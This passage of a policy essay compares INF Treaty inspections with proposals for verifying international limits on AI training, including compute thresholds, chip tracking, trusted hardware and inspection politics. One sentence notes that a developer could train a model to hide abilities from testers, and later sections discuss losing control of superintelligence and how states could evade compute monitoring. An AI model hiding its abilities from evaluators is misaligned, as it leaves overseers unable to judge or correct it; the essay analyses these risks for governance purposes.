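In March 1987 the United States originally proposed inspections that included the right to search any undeclared site where it suspected hidden missiles. Officials described this as inspection "anywhere, at any time". They had good reason to expect a refusal, given the Soviet record.

By July, however, Moscow had accepted much of the American plan in principle, including the exchange of data, observed destruction and inspections of missile sites. It was also willing to discuss going further and wanted the same access to American bases in Europe and to private companies' factories. American officials now had to consider that Soviet officers might arrive at short notice at a weapons laboratory, an intelligence station or an aircraft plant. Allied governments worried about similar inspections on their own territory, and lawyers asked whether the US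 Constitution allowed foreign inspectors to search private property without a warrant.

In August 1987 the United States withdrew its demand for strict inspection. It said publicly that such inspection was less necessary because the two sides were now going to eliminate all the missiles. But Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, acknowledged that the more officials thought about applying it to the United States, the more difficult it looked.

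The public explanation was partly right, because under a total ban, finding any missile proves a violation. But a ban doesn't help inspectors find missiles in places they can't enter, which had been the purpose of the original demand. The concern about Soviet spying probably mattered more. It also shaped the American inspection agency. The agency was placed in the Defense Department partly because the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about Soviet inspectors on American bases, and the director of the FBI chose the agency's deputy director for counterintelligence.

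In 1988 American officials returned to the idea of inspection anywhere at any time. Carlucci, by then defence secretary, and Nitze told the Senate that the next treaty, on strategic weapons, might well need some form of it.

Even without it, the INF system was one of the strictest ever agreed. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of checks and how much access inspectors had. The INF Treaty came third with 54, behind START I with 59 and New START with 57. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The scores measure written rules and depend on how the researchers weighted each feature, so they are a poor guide to the odds of catching a cheat.

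They attribute the high scores to symmetry, since Washington and Moscow each had the motive and the power to demand strict checks of the other. The events of August 1987 suggest that symmetry also limits how strict the checks can be. Each side had to accept any check it demanded of the other, and the United States had secrets to protect.

### The inspections after 1991

The Soviet Union broke up seven months after the last SS-20 was destroyed, and six of the new countries had sites that inspectors could visit. Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan took an active part in the inspections and joined the United States on the commission. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had one site each and left most of the work to the others.

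The short-notice inspections continued until 31 May 2001, when the right to make them expired. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009, but they were there under START I, to count permitted missiles. When the United States later suspected that Russia's 9M729 cruise missile violated the INF Treaty, it no longer had the right to send inspectors to check.

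## Whether limits on AI could be checked as well

INF inspectors could often tell which type a missile was by measuring its stages. An inspector in a data centre would see cabinets full of chips, which look the same whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model. Baker (2023) warned in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the difficulty of checking compliance might rule out an AI agreement even if governments could agree on its rules. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that this difficulty sets AI apart from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. More hopeful researchers have looked for something easier to count than the models themselves.

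### What inspectors could count

Ideally, an agreement would limit models' abilities, since those are what make them dangerous. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft, would prefer such a limit, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. By the time a finished model is tested, it may already have dangerous abilities. Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, and a developer could train a model to hide some of its abilities from the testers.

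Research is even harder to observe, because an important advance may be just an idea and a few pages of code. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would therefore monitor the researchers. They would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where those people were employed, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work.

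In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that rival states could rely much on interviews. A government could keep anyone who had seen a violation away from the interviewers, or give secret work only to people it trusted.

Most proposals would limit training runs. A large run is industrial in scale but produces no outward sign as distinctive as the plume of a missile test, so an outside observer could see that a data centre was busy without knowing what it was doing. According to Harack and colleagues, even detailed power readings from inside the building can't yet be used to reliably tell one kind of work from another. Inspectors would need the operator's records, or their own instruments next to the chips.

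The data centres are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would be hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites a tenth of that size. But satellites give only a rough count of the chips inside. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates for Huawei's site at Horinger differ by enough chips to fill a very large data centre.

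Chips are the closest equivalent to missiles because they are physical and expensive, and very few companies can make the best ones. TSMC of Taiwan produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory and track the chip to a data centre.

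This would not cover chips that companies have already sold, and China is building its own supply chain. Finding a chip also does not show what it is used for, since the same chip can train a medical model or one for weapons. The proposals therefore use chip counts to find training runs. Harack and colleagues note that the world's supply of chips is finite, so every chip inspectors account for leaves fewer for a hidden project, unless a secret factory is making more.

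*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that American export controls could serve as practice for checking limits on AI. For example, an auditor could direct a live video tour of a foreign data centre to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer said they would be. The experience would be useful, but a company that wants to buy more chips has a reason to cooperate that a rival's army does not.

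### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft limits the total number of calculations in a training run:

| Calculations in the run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | A report in advance, with the code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
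| More than 10²³, to train an existing model further | A ban |

These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues, who call their numbers best guesses, set the limits low because nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce something dangerous.

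The draft also limits unmonitored hardware in one place or on one network to 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to move any larger cluster into a declared facility, or declare the facility that already houses it, and list the cluster's chips. The country would have to update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

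The 16-chip limit is meant to make a forbidden run impractically slow. The time a run takes is

time = calculations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved).

An H100 can do 990 trillion calculations a second with numbers stored in 16 bits. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let the chip work twice as fast. They also assume that the chips achieve half their maximum speed, since chips in a cluster spend some of their time waiting for data. The doubling and the halving cancel out, so 16 chips manage 16 × 990 trillion, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, calculations a second. They would take:

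- 7.3 days to reach 10²², where monitoring begins;
- 73 days to reach 10²³, the limit for further training of an existing model;
- two years to reach 10²⁴, the limit for a new model.

If the chips used 16-bit numbers at the same efficiency, each of these times would double. The owner of 16 chips could therefore cross the monitoring threshold in a week or two, but would need years to train a forbidden new model.

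A government that wanted to cheat would use more chips, so the table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters. It also adds a run of 10²⁶, which is closer in size to the largest runs companies have carried out.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ | How easily others could find the cluster, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | The draft does not require monitoring |
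| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Finding clusters below this size may be quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ calculations in less than two weeks, perhaps before anyone noticed it. The scheme can tolerate this only because the limit is far below the scale that its designers expect to be dangerous. A cheat who needed 10²⁶ calculations would have to hide 1,000 chips for three years, or 10,000 for four months. If governments negotiated a higher limit to please their companies, they would lose some of that safety margin.

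### Checking a computation without reading it

Inspectors would need to check how the chips are used as well as where they are, because most of them would keep running under MIRI's draft. Some checks on their use are simple. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025, so inspectors could require slow cables. If they still couldn't tell what a data centre was doing, the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off, which is easy to confirm.

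Harack and colleagues want to allow more than that. They ask whether one government could prove to another that its computers had obeyed a rule without revealing what they computed. They deliberately make the problem hard by assuming that developers can spread a training run over many small sites, that training methods improve quickly, and that the treaty covers even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies.

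Their main proposal would work roughly like this:

1. Inspectors from both countries examine the equipment in a data centre. Cameras, seals and other sensors then watch for tampering.
2. As the chips work, trusted hardware produces a short code for each piece of data. The code doesn't reveal the data, but altered data would no longer match it. The other government receives the codes.
3. The owner later sends the full records, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments have inspected. Computers there confirm that the records match the codes.
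4. The other government's test programs, whose contents are also secret, run on the records. Both governments learn whether the run obeyed the rules, and the neutral centre deletes the data.

The trusted hardware could be part of the AI chip. Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which keeps data secret from outsiders and certifies which program the chip ran. Adding new features would take several years, and each side would worry that the other had hidden something in the design. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

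Separate devices on the network cables could be much simpler. Because they don't have to be as fast as AI chips, the two countries might build them together in an older type of factory. Harack and colleagues think such devices could take as little as several months to design, build and install. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a related method that records the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This resembles the watch on the factory gates at Votkinsk and has the same limitation, since it can't detect undeclared computers.

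Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could already verify some agreements, such as one to pool AI resources for a common purpose. Governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but this could change. A crash programme covering a few important data centres might take about a year, and wider coverage might take one to three years of intense effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying limits on AI in weapons, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it.

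These are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Harack and colleagues say it isn't yet clear that the neutral data centre is possible, and that few if any institutions can withstand a sustained attack by the world's best hackers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that ordinary inspections of data centres are feasible now but take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. It also cites a judgment that the strictest audits, meant to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to begin with inspectors, slow cables and switched-off chips, and add more sophisticated methods later.

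### What an inspection gives away

A government might refuse even an effective method of checking limits on AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring is the reason rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both could save money by doing so. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information may expose weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a war.

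Rival governments can reach an agreement only if each can safely reveal as much as the other needs to see to trust the agreement. In August 1987 the United States withdrew its own demand for inspections anywhere because it found that they would expose more than it could safely reveal. Harack and colleagues mention a case that ended badly, in which Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he feared that they would expose the security apparatus that protected him.

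AI could push *a* and *b* in the wrong directions. A few dozen hidden SS-20s would have added little to the Soviet arsenal, so Washington could accept some uncertainty. If one hidden training run could produce a superintelligence, a government would want to be nearly certain that its rival had none. But the rival's data centres might hold commercial secrets, intelligence work and military plans on the same machines. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments start keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would let them reveal more later at little risk.

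*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares data centres with two older technologies that Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold many trade secrets. A data centre is nearly as visible as a silo but, like a fermenter, has both civilian and military uses.

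Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring can make the problem of secrets worse. He considers a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. To check the declarations, each would collect data on the other's chips, power use and networks. AI systems could search that data for violations, but they could also use it to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable the country's computers are, and how fast it could mobilise them in a crisis. Each side could also store the data, so its rival would have to worry about what future AI systems might find in it.

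A government that feared this would hand over less. The other side would then be less sure of compliance, and opponents of the agreement at home would demand stricter inspections, which would revive the fear of spying. In Daley's account, a technically better monitor can therefore make agreement harder.

The INF inspections offer some evidence that each improvement in monitoring may cause a dispute over secrets, but one that can still be settled. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk, the most powerful check in the inspections, also caused their worst dispute, which the two sides settled within weeks.

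Daley proposes designing each check so that it gives a yes or no about compliance and little else, and so that the inspected country can verify what information left the building. The neutral data centre would be one way to do this. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody knows whether their methods would work against a hostile state. The methods also couldn't stop an intelligence agency from combining a yes or no with what it had learned elsewhere.

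Even with better instruments, governments would have to decide how much certainty is enough. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that neither figure came from an earthquake expert. Both were political judgments about how much risk to accept. With AI, the governments would have to decide how large a hidden training run they needed to detect, and how soon. Daley notes that evidence arriving after a model had been trained and copied would show what had happened but come too late to serve as a warning. Harack and colleagues suggest locking the chips until both sides have approved the plan for a run, so that the check would take place before training began.

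### Who would do the inspecting

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University brought together about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students for two days to look for lessons for AI in its treaty data. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 arrangements for checking compliance in treaties made between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same data.

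Both teams found that the number of parties largely predicts who inspects. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements, as they did under the INF Treaty. In treaties with more members, an international body carried out the inspections in 47 per cent of cases. Such bodies also carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications, in which inspectors investigate a suspected violation. They used cameras and other remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. But all ten clauses that protected satellites and similar monitoring from interference were in treaties between two countries.

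Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a worldwide AI treaty would need a new inspectorate to continuously monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an on-site inspection, because governments have often been unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

They also expect AI inspectors to be hard to hire. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would also have to keep revising their procedures because AI changes so much in 6 to 24 months, whereas the procedures that chemical weapons inspectors adopted in 1997 still largely work.

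The numbers cover what negotiators wrote into treaties, not how well each kind of inspector caught cheating. Much of the pattern for two-country treaties probably reflects the habits of Washington and Moscow. Still, the pattern suggests that the United States and China would want to inspect each other, at least at first. But chip production also depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands and other places that an agreement between two governments would not bind. That is a reason for the central technical body in MIRI's draft.

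Governments may also sign an agreement without inspectors. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, which it considers a political choice and a fragile one. The statements Washington and Beijing have made about AI so far have no oversight either.

### INF methods and their counterparts

Most of the INF Treaty's methods have some equivalent in the proposals for AI:

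| INF Treaty | Closest counterpart for AI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of missiles and their sites, updated every six months | Lists of chips and their sites, updated every 90 days | A small cluster fits in an ordinary building |
| A ban on flight tests | A limit on training runs | Satellites can't recognise a training run |
| Satellites, and shelter roofs opened on request | Satellites, and readings of heat and power | They show a data centre's size but not its use |
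| Inspectors at the factory gates | Tracking of new chips, and recording of data that enters or leaves a data centre | Inspectors may not know what the data means |
| An X-ray of the canister | Secret tests on the records of a training run | Nobody has built the full system |
| Short visits to declared sites | Inspectors or instruments that stay | A data centre can change its work within minutes of a visit |
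| Watching crews destroy missiles | Watching crews destroy chips, or delete models | This works for chips, but a deleted model may have copies |

Chip inspectors would also lack the advantage of a total ban. MIRI's draft would give each country a legal reason to keep engineers, spare parts and factories, just as keeping SS-20s in Asia would have given Moscow one. But a large cluster outside a declared facility would itself be a violation, like an SS-20 outside its declared area.

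A limit on calculations also becomes looser with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third each year as training methods improve. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today, and would take 16 unmonitored chips two years to train, would take them eight months next year and 81 days the year after. In a little over four years it would need 10²² calculations, and anyone with 16 chips could train it in a week without asking permission.

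The range of an INF missile did not increase in storage, but as AI training becomes more efficient, developers can train more capable models within the same computing limit. MIRI proposes letting the central body lower the limits and banning research into more efficient training. Lower limits would bring smaller clusters under inspection, which are the hardest for inspectors to find, and enforcing the research ban would depend on monitoring people. A single discovery could also improve efficiency faster than the average rate. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the calculations needed for training by a factor of about seven.

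Models can also improve without a new training run if their owners use more computing power for each answer. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through their ordinary use. That assumption has become harder to rely on as AI companies use their models to do more of their own research. If it is wrong, inspectors would have to monitor what models are doing as well as what companies are training, and Scher and colleagues warn that this might be impossible.

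The problem in the last row of the table has no remedy. American inspectors who watched an SS-20 explode knew that the missile could never be used again, but a government could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy on a few disks. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a set of data. For an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, it is impossible.

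MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing AI models but try to stop anyone from training much better ones. That would work only if governments agreed before a company built the model they feared. The INF Treaty eliminated the SS-20 missile eleven years after Moscow began deploying it, but inspectors trying to eliminate a dangerous model that long after it was built would have no way of knowing how many copies were left.

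## What the two sides gave up, and what an AI agreement would ask them to give up

Even if inspectors could verify a limit on AI, governments would reject it if it made them give up too much. The INF Treaty eliminated only a small part of each side's nuclear forces, but some Western critics still thought NATO was giving up something it couldn't replace.

### A small part of two large arsenals

The missiles that the treaty abolished carried 1,939 warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*. The United States had 108 Pershing IIs and 256 cruise missiles in service with one warhead each, so the other 1,575 warheads were Soviet. Later estimates put the total stockpiles in 1987 at roughly 23,500 American warheads and 38,000 Soviet ones. On these figures, the treaty affected about 1.5 per cent of the American stockpile, 4 per cent of the Soviet one and 3 per cent of the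 combined total. These percentages overstate the loss, because both countries could reuse the warheads.

The Soviet Union gave up its best weapon for a nuclear attack on Western Europe, but it could still carry out such an attack. It could aim some of its intercontinental missiles at London or Bonn, and it kept its bombers, its submarines and more than 1,200 missiles and rockets with ranges too short for the treaty to cover.

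In exchange, the United States gave up the Pershing II, the missile Soviet leaders feared most. American submarines could still have destroyed Moscow, but in 1987 their missiles were less accurate than the Pershing II and so less suited to killing Soviet leaders in their bunkers. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but its other weapons could perform most of the same missions.

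### What the Western critics feared

General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander until June 1987, cared more about what warheads could hit than about how many there were. He thought NATO's conventional forces could hold off a Soviet attack for less than two weeks. His orders were to ask for permission to use nuclear weapons before his defence collapsed. He would then have wanted to strike targets inside the Soviet Union, so that Moscow could not expect only its allies and victims to suffer.

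Governments had presented the American missiles to the public as an answer to the SS-20. Rogers wrote that NATO would have needed them anyway, because it could no longer count on its ageing aircraft to reach Soviet territory. CIA staff sent his article to the agency's director before a Senate hearing, and it now appears in the CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988).

American officials replied that NATO had other nuclear weapons. In April 1987 Rogers explained why he found each of them a poor substitute, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Maintaining credible deterrence in Europe*:

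| What NATO would keep | Rogers's objection |
|---|---|
| Aircraft with nuclear bombs | Soviet air defences would shoot many down, NATO needed them against Soviet tanks, and the F-111 could reach only the western Soviet Union |
| Cruise missiles on ships | They were slow, sometimes scarce and hard to coordinate with other forces |
| Cruise missiles on aircraft | They were too heavy for the F-111, and Moscow might mistake a B-52 carrying them for the start of an all-out attack |
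| Submarine missiles | Moscow could not tell a limited strike from a full one, and might fire everything it had |
| Lance battlefield missiles | NATO had 95 with a range of about 115 km, against more than 1,200 Soviet weapons with ranges of up to 300 km |

His case was stronger for the Pershing II than for the ground-launched cruise missiles, which were as slow as the naval ones. The ground-launched cruise missiles carried about 70 per cent of the American warheads the treaty removed from service.

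Nixon and Kissinger worried more about the alliance. In April 1987 they wrote that signing would be "a profound mistake" unless Moscow also gave up its advantage in conventional forces (Los Angeles Times, November 1987). Reagan's officials never pressed this demand, which they thought would kill the treaty.

Kissinger developed the argument in Newsweek on 12 October. A former national security adviser sent the article to Reagan the same day, and it survives in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *WHORM Subject File Code* (2023). Kissinger doubted that Moscow would give up more warheads than Washington without getting something in return. He thought that return was the separation of the United States from Europe, which strategists called "decoupling". With the missiles gone, the Soviet Union might one day threaten Europe while sparing America. He also said the last four NATO commanders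 were uneasy about the agreement. But he didn't want the Senate to reject it, because European voters no longer supported the missiles and rejecting the agreement would not restore that support.

The weaker link that alarmed Bonn had some appeal in Washington. Gassert and colleagues write that the United States was relieved to regain the freedom to decide how to respond to a Soviet attack on Europe, without automatic escalation to nuclear war. An ally can therefore lose more from an agreement than the country that signs it.

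George Shultz answered Nixon and Kissinger in TIME's *A Reply to Nixon and Kissinger*, under the line "We should collect our winnings". Rogers's successor, General John Galvin, also disagreed with Rogers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Chief Endorses INF Treaty*, Galvin told the Senate in early 1988 that the treaty carried avoidable risks, but that he could still defend Europe under it and the Senate should approve it.

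### What happened to NATO's defences

By November 1987 Rogers had conceded defeat and was urging governments to modernise the 4,600 nuclear weapons NATO would keep in Europe, according to Stars and Stripes' *Rogers wants tactical nuke upgrade* (1987). If that figure is right, the treaty removed only about 7 per cent of NATO's nuclear weapons there.

The main proposal was a new Lance missile with a range just below the treaty's 500 km limit. A writer in The New York Review of Books asked why governments wanted to regain through modernisation what they had just agreed to give up through diplomacy. Kissinger had predicted that no West German government would keep supporting missiles that could hit only Germans. The new Lance would have reached somewhat further, but Kohl's government still resisted it. NATO postponed the decision in May 1989, and President Bush cancelled the missile a year later.

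By then the Soviet threat was shrinking. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced cuts of 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks. In November 1990 a treaty on conventional forces in Europe set equal limits on NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks, artillery and aircraft. Nixon and Kissinger had wanted something like this as a condition of the INF Treaty, but it came three years after the INF Treaty was signed without that condition. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991.

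Rogers may have been right in 1987 about the gap he described, but the Soviet Union changed before the gap was tested. No Western government could have counted on that change when the treaty was signed.

### Two tests of a dual-use technology

Rogers and his opponents argued about whether other weapons could replace the missiles. The missiles had no civilian use, so nobody had to consider how the treaty would affect hospitals or software companies, but a limit on AI could affect both.

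In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer two tests for technologies with both military and civilian uses. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one. They judge this by what the equipment looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed, and how fast it could be converted from one use to the other. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more an inspector needs to see.

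Their second test is how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. They judge this by the range of its uses and how cheap it is to add another. The more deeply it is built in, the more an inspector might learn about things the agreement doesn't cover.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Intercontinental missiles since 1970. Agreements are easiest here | Warships, aircraft and cruise missiles. Agreements restrict inspections or do without them |
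| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology. Agreements need intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 and recent drones. Agreements almost always fail |

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies, some in more than one period, which gave 29 cases. They judge that 23 strongly support their theory. They made the ratings themselves, and categories such as "motor vehicles" are very broad, so another researcher might place some cases differently. The only agreement they found in the bottom right corner of the table, which they call the "dead zone", is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

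INF missiles easily pass the first test, because a Pershing II on its launcher looked like nothing in civilian life. They do less well on the second. The missiles had almost no place in the economy, but armies used them and similar weapons for many tasks. Vaynman and Volpe think this explains why the two governments let the right to inspect expire. Each worried that the other would use inspections to study other weapons.

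Washington and Moscow failed to agree a ban on anti-satellite weapons in talks between 1987 and 1989, while they were signing and carrying out the INF Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the failure to the technology, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. But Reagan's determination to protect his missile defence programme from limits may explain it equally well.

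Frontier AI does badly on both tests. The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and switching it from one to the other may take only new instructions. AI is also spreading into almost every kind of office work and many weapons. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that it belongs in the dead zone. Its many uses also mean that an agreement would require more sacrifice, because a country that gave up a powerful model would lose a tool for its programmers and scientists along with any military benefit.

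A technology's place in the table can change. In 1964 the two superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union launched its spacecraft with the same rockets and from the same sites. By the early 1970s both countries were putting their missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack. Space rockets still stood on open pads, so the two were easy to tell apart.

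In a later essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe suggest deliberately making military AI recognisable. The leading countries and companies would form a "cartel" that required AI in weapons to run on separate networks or special hardware, or to carry a technical mark. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. The scheme could help with weapons that governments admit to having, but a government with a secret weapon could leave off the mark.

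Vaynman and Volpe's first test, whether an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, matters less for a ban on superintelligence because the ban would apply to a drug company's superintelligence as well as an army's. Inspectors would only need to know whether someone was building a forbidden system. They would still risk exposing a country's other secrets.

### Three agreements and their costs

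Proposals for an AI agreement differ widely in what they would require states to give up. The table compares a ban on superintelligence, a ban on particular dangerous abilities, and a rule that AI must not decide to launch nuclear weapons.

| Agreement | What each side would lose | What it could use instead | Would the leader fear losing a decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | The wealth and power it might bring, and probably some better ordinary models | Existing models, and specialised AI for fields such as medicine | Yes, if it expects to control the system |
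| No models with certain dangerous abilities | Little if the ban covers help with biological weapons, much more if it covers hacking | Human experts, and restricted models for approved laboratories | Not over biological weapons, but probably over hacking |
| No AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Some speed in a crisis | Human commanders, and submarines that can survive a first strike | Probably not |

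The broader governments make a ban on superintelligence, the more countries would have to give up. MIRI's draft sets a low limit on training runs, so countries would give up many ordinary improvements in AI as well as superintelligence. The broad definition in Sanders and Casar's bill could have the same effect.

The United States and China would also give up different things. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, and China would give up its hope of overtaking. But China would no longer have to fear an American superintelligence, much as the Soviet Union no longer had to fear the Pershing II. Because China is behind, the United States would gain less from an agreement, unless it also feared its own companies' systems.

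History partly supports McGuire, who wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that both governments put leadership in AI ahead of safety. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre, points out that most countries have given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. Lamberth and Scharre's explanation is that governments resist limits on weapons they consider uniquely useful militarily, however terrible. They also find that a weapon can be easier to ban before armed forces depend on it, and no armed force yet depends on superintelligence.

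Governments may also overrate what they would be giving up. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even very advanced AI could end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, without ever having practised on the real target. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep important systems off the internet. A perfect missile defence would face similar problems. If Fearon is right, a country that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion, and the winner's advantage would fall short of total domination. The chance to become far richer and stronger in conventional weapons would still be a great deal to give up.

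**Dangerous abilities.** A ban on models that help people make biological weapons would require governments to give up much less. The United States and China have both renounced such weapons, and neither gains when a terrorist can make one. Fearon thinks the spread of this kind of power to individuals and small groups is the main security threat from advanced AI. Some vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool, but governments could let approved laboratories use restricted versions.

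An AI agreement would probably burden China more. An American company that sells access to a model can refuse some requests and check who is asking. Many leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which lets users remove the safeguards. To comply, those companies might have to stop publishing their best models, and China would lose some of the influence it gains from open-weight models.

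Hacking is a harder case because governments do it themselves. A model that finds flaws in a rival's software can also find flaws in its owner's software for engineers to fix. A country that gave up this ability might weaken both its spying and its banks' defences. Human experts could do some of the work, but more slowly. Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons and modern biotechnology in the same dead zone, so a ban on help with biological weapons could require countries to give up little and still be very hard to check.

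Each side would give up least by promising to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike does not have to respond within minutes, so it would lose little if a president reacted more slowly than a machine might. Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in 2024.

Other limits on military AI would require rivals to give up more. If armies agreed not to let AI choose targets in battle, each would have to worry that the other's drones would react first. Lamberth and Scharre warn that restraint in war rarely survives a violation, even an accidental one. Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. Then, in August 1940, German crews bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint soon collapsed.

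The nuclear rule and a narrow ban on biological help are the closest to the INF Treaty in what countries would give up, because each country would keep other means of defending itself. Neither would stop a race to superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would, but the leading country would have to give up what it may see as a decisive advantage, which neither side had to do under the INF Treaty.

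### Whether an uncontrollable system is an advantage

Supporters of a ban can reply, as Scher of MIRI does, that a superintelligence nobody could control would not be an advantage. If so, states would give up little by agreeing to a ban.

A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the chance of control. Suppose a government thinks that whoever builds superintelligence has a probability *p* of controlling it. Winning the race would be worth *V* if the government kept control and would cost *L* if it didn't. The expected value of winning is

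*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

If a ban that everyone obeys is worth zero on the same scale, it is better than winning whenever *p* is less than *L* ÷ (*L* + *V*). For example, if losing control would be ten times as bad as victory would be good, a government that thinks control is possible should still prefer the ban unless it is more than 91 per cent sure of keeping control.

The result changes if the government expects its rival to go ahead. The government would suffer a loss *R* if the rival built the system and controlled it, and everyone would suffer *L* if the rival lost control. The rival's victory would therefore be worth −*pR* − (1 − *p*)*L* to the government, which is worse than its own victory by *p*(*V* + *R*), a positive amount whenever *p* is above zero. A government that sees even a small chance of control would rather win the race than lose it, although it might much prefer that nobody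 raced. It would stop only if it trusted that its rival had stopped too.

This assumes that racing does not make control less likely. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. If so, *p* falls as the race speeds up, and a ban becomes more attractive to both sides.

The argument that there is no advantage to surrender therefore rests on several beliefs:

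1. The builders could not control the system, and research would not solve the problem in time.
2. The damage would reach the country that built it, and would outweigh anything it had gained.
3. No safer system just below the forbidden level would give its owner a decisive advantage.
4. Each government believes all this, and can tell that its rival does too.

AI companies improve their models in steps, and each step so far has produced revenue and useful abilities. So a government could agree that superintelligence would be a disaster and still want to get as close to it as possible. Nobody knows where the danger begins, so a government that tried this could go too far by accident.

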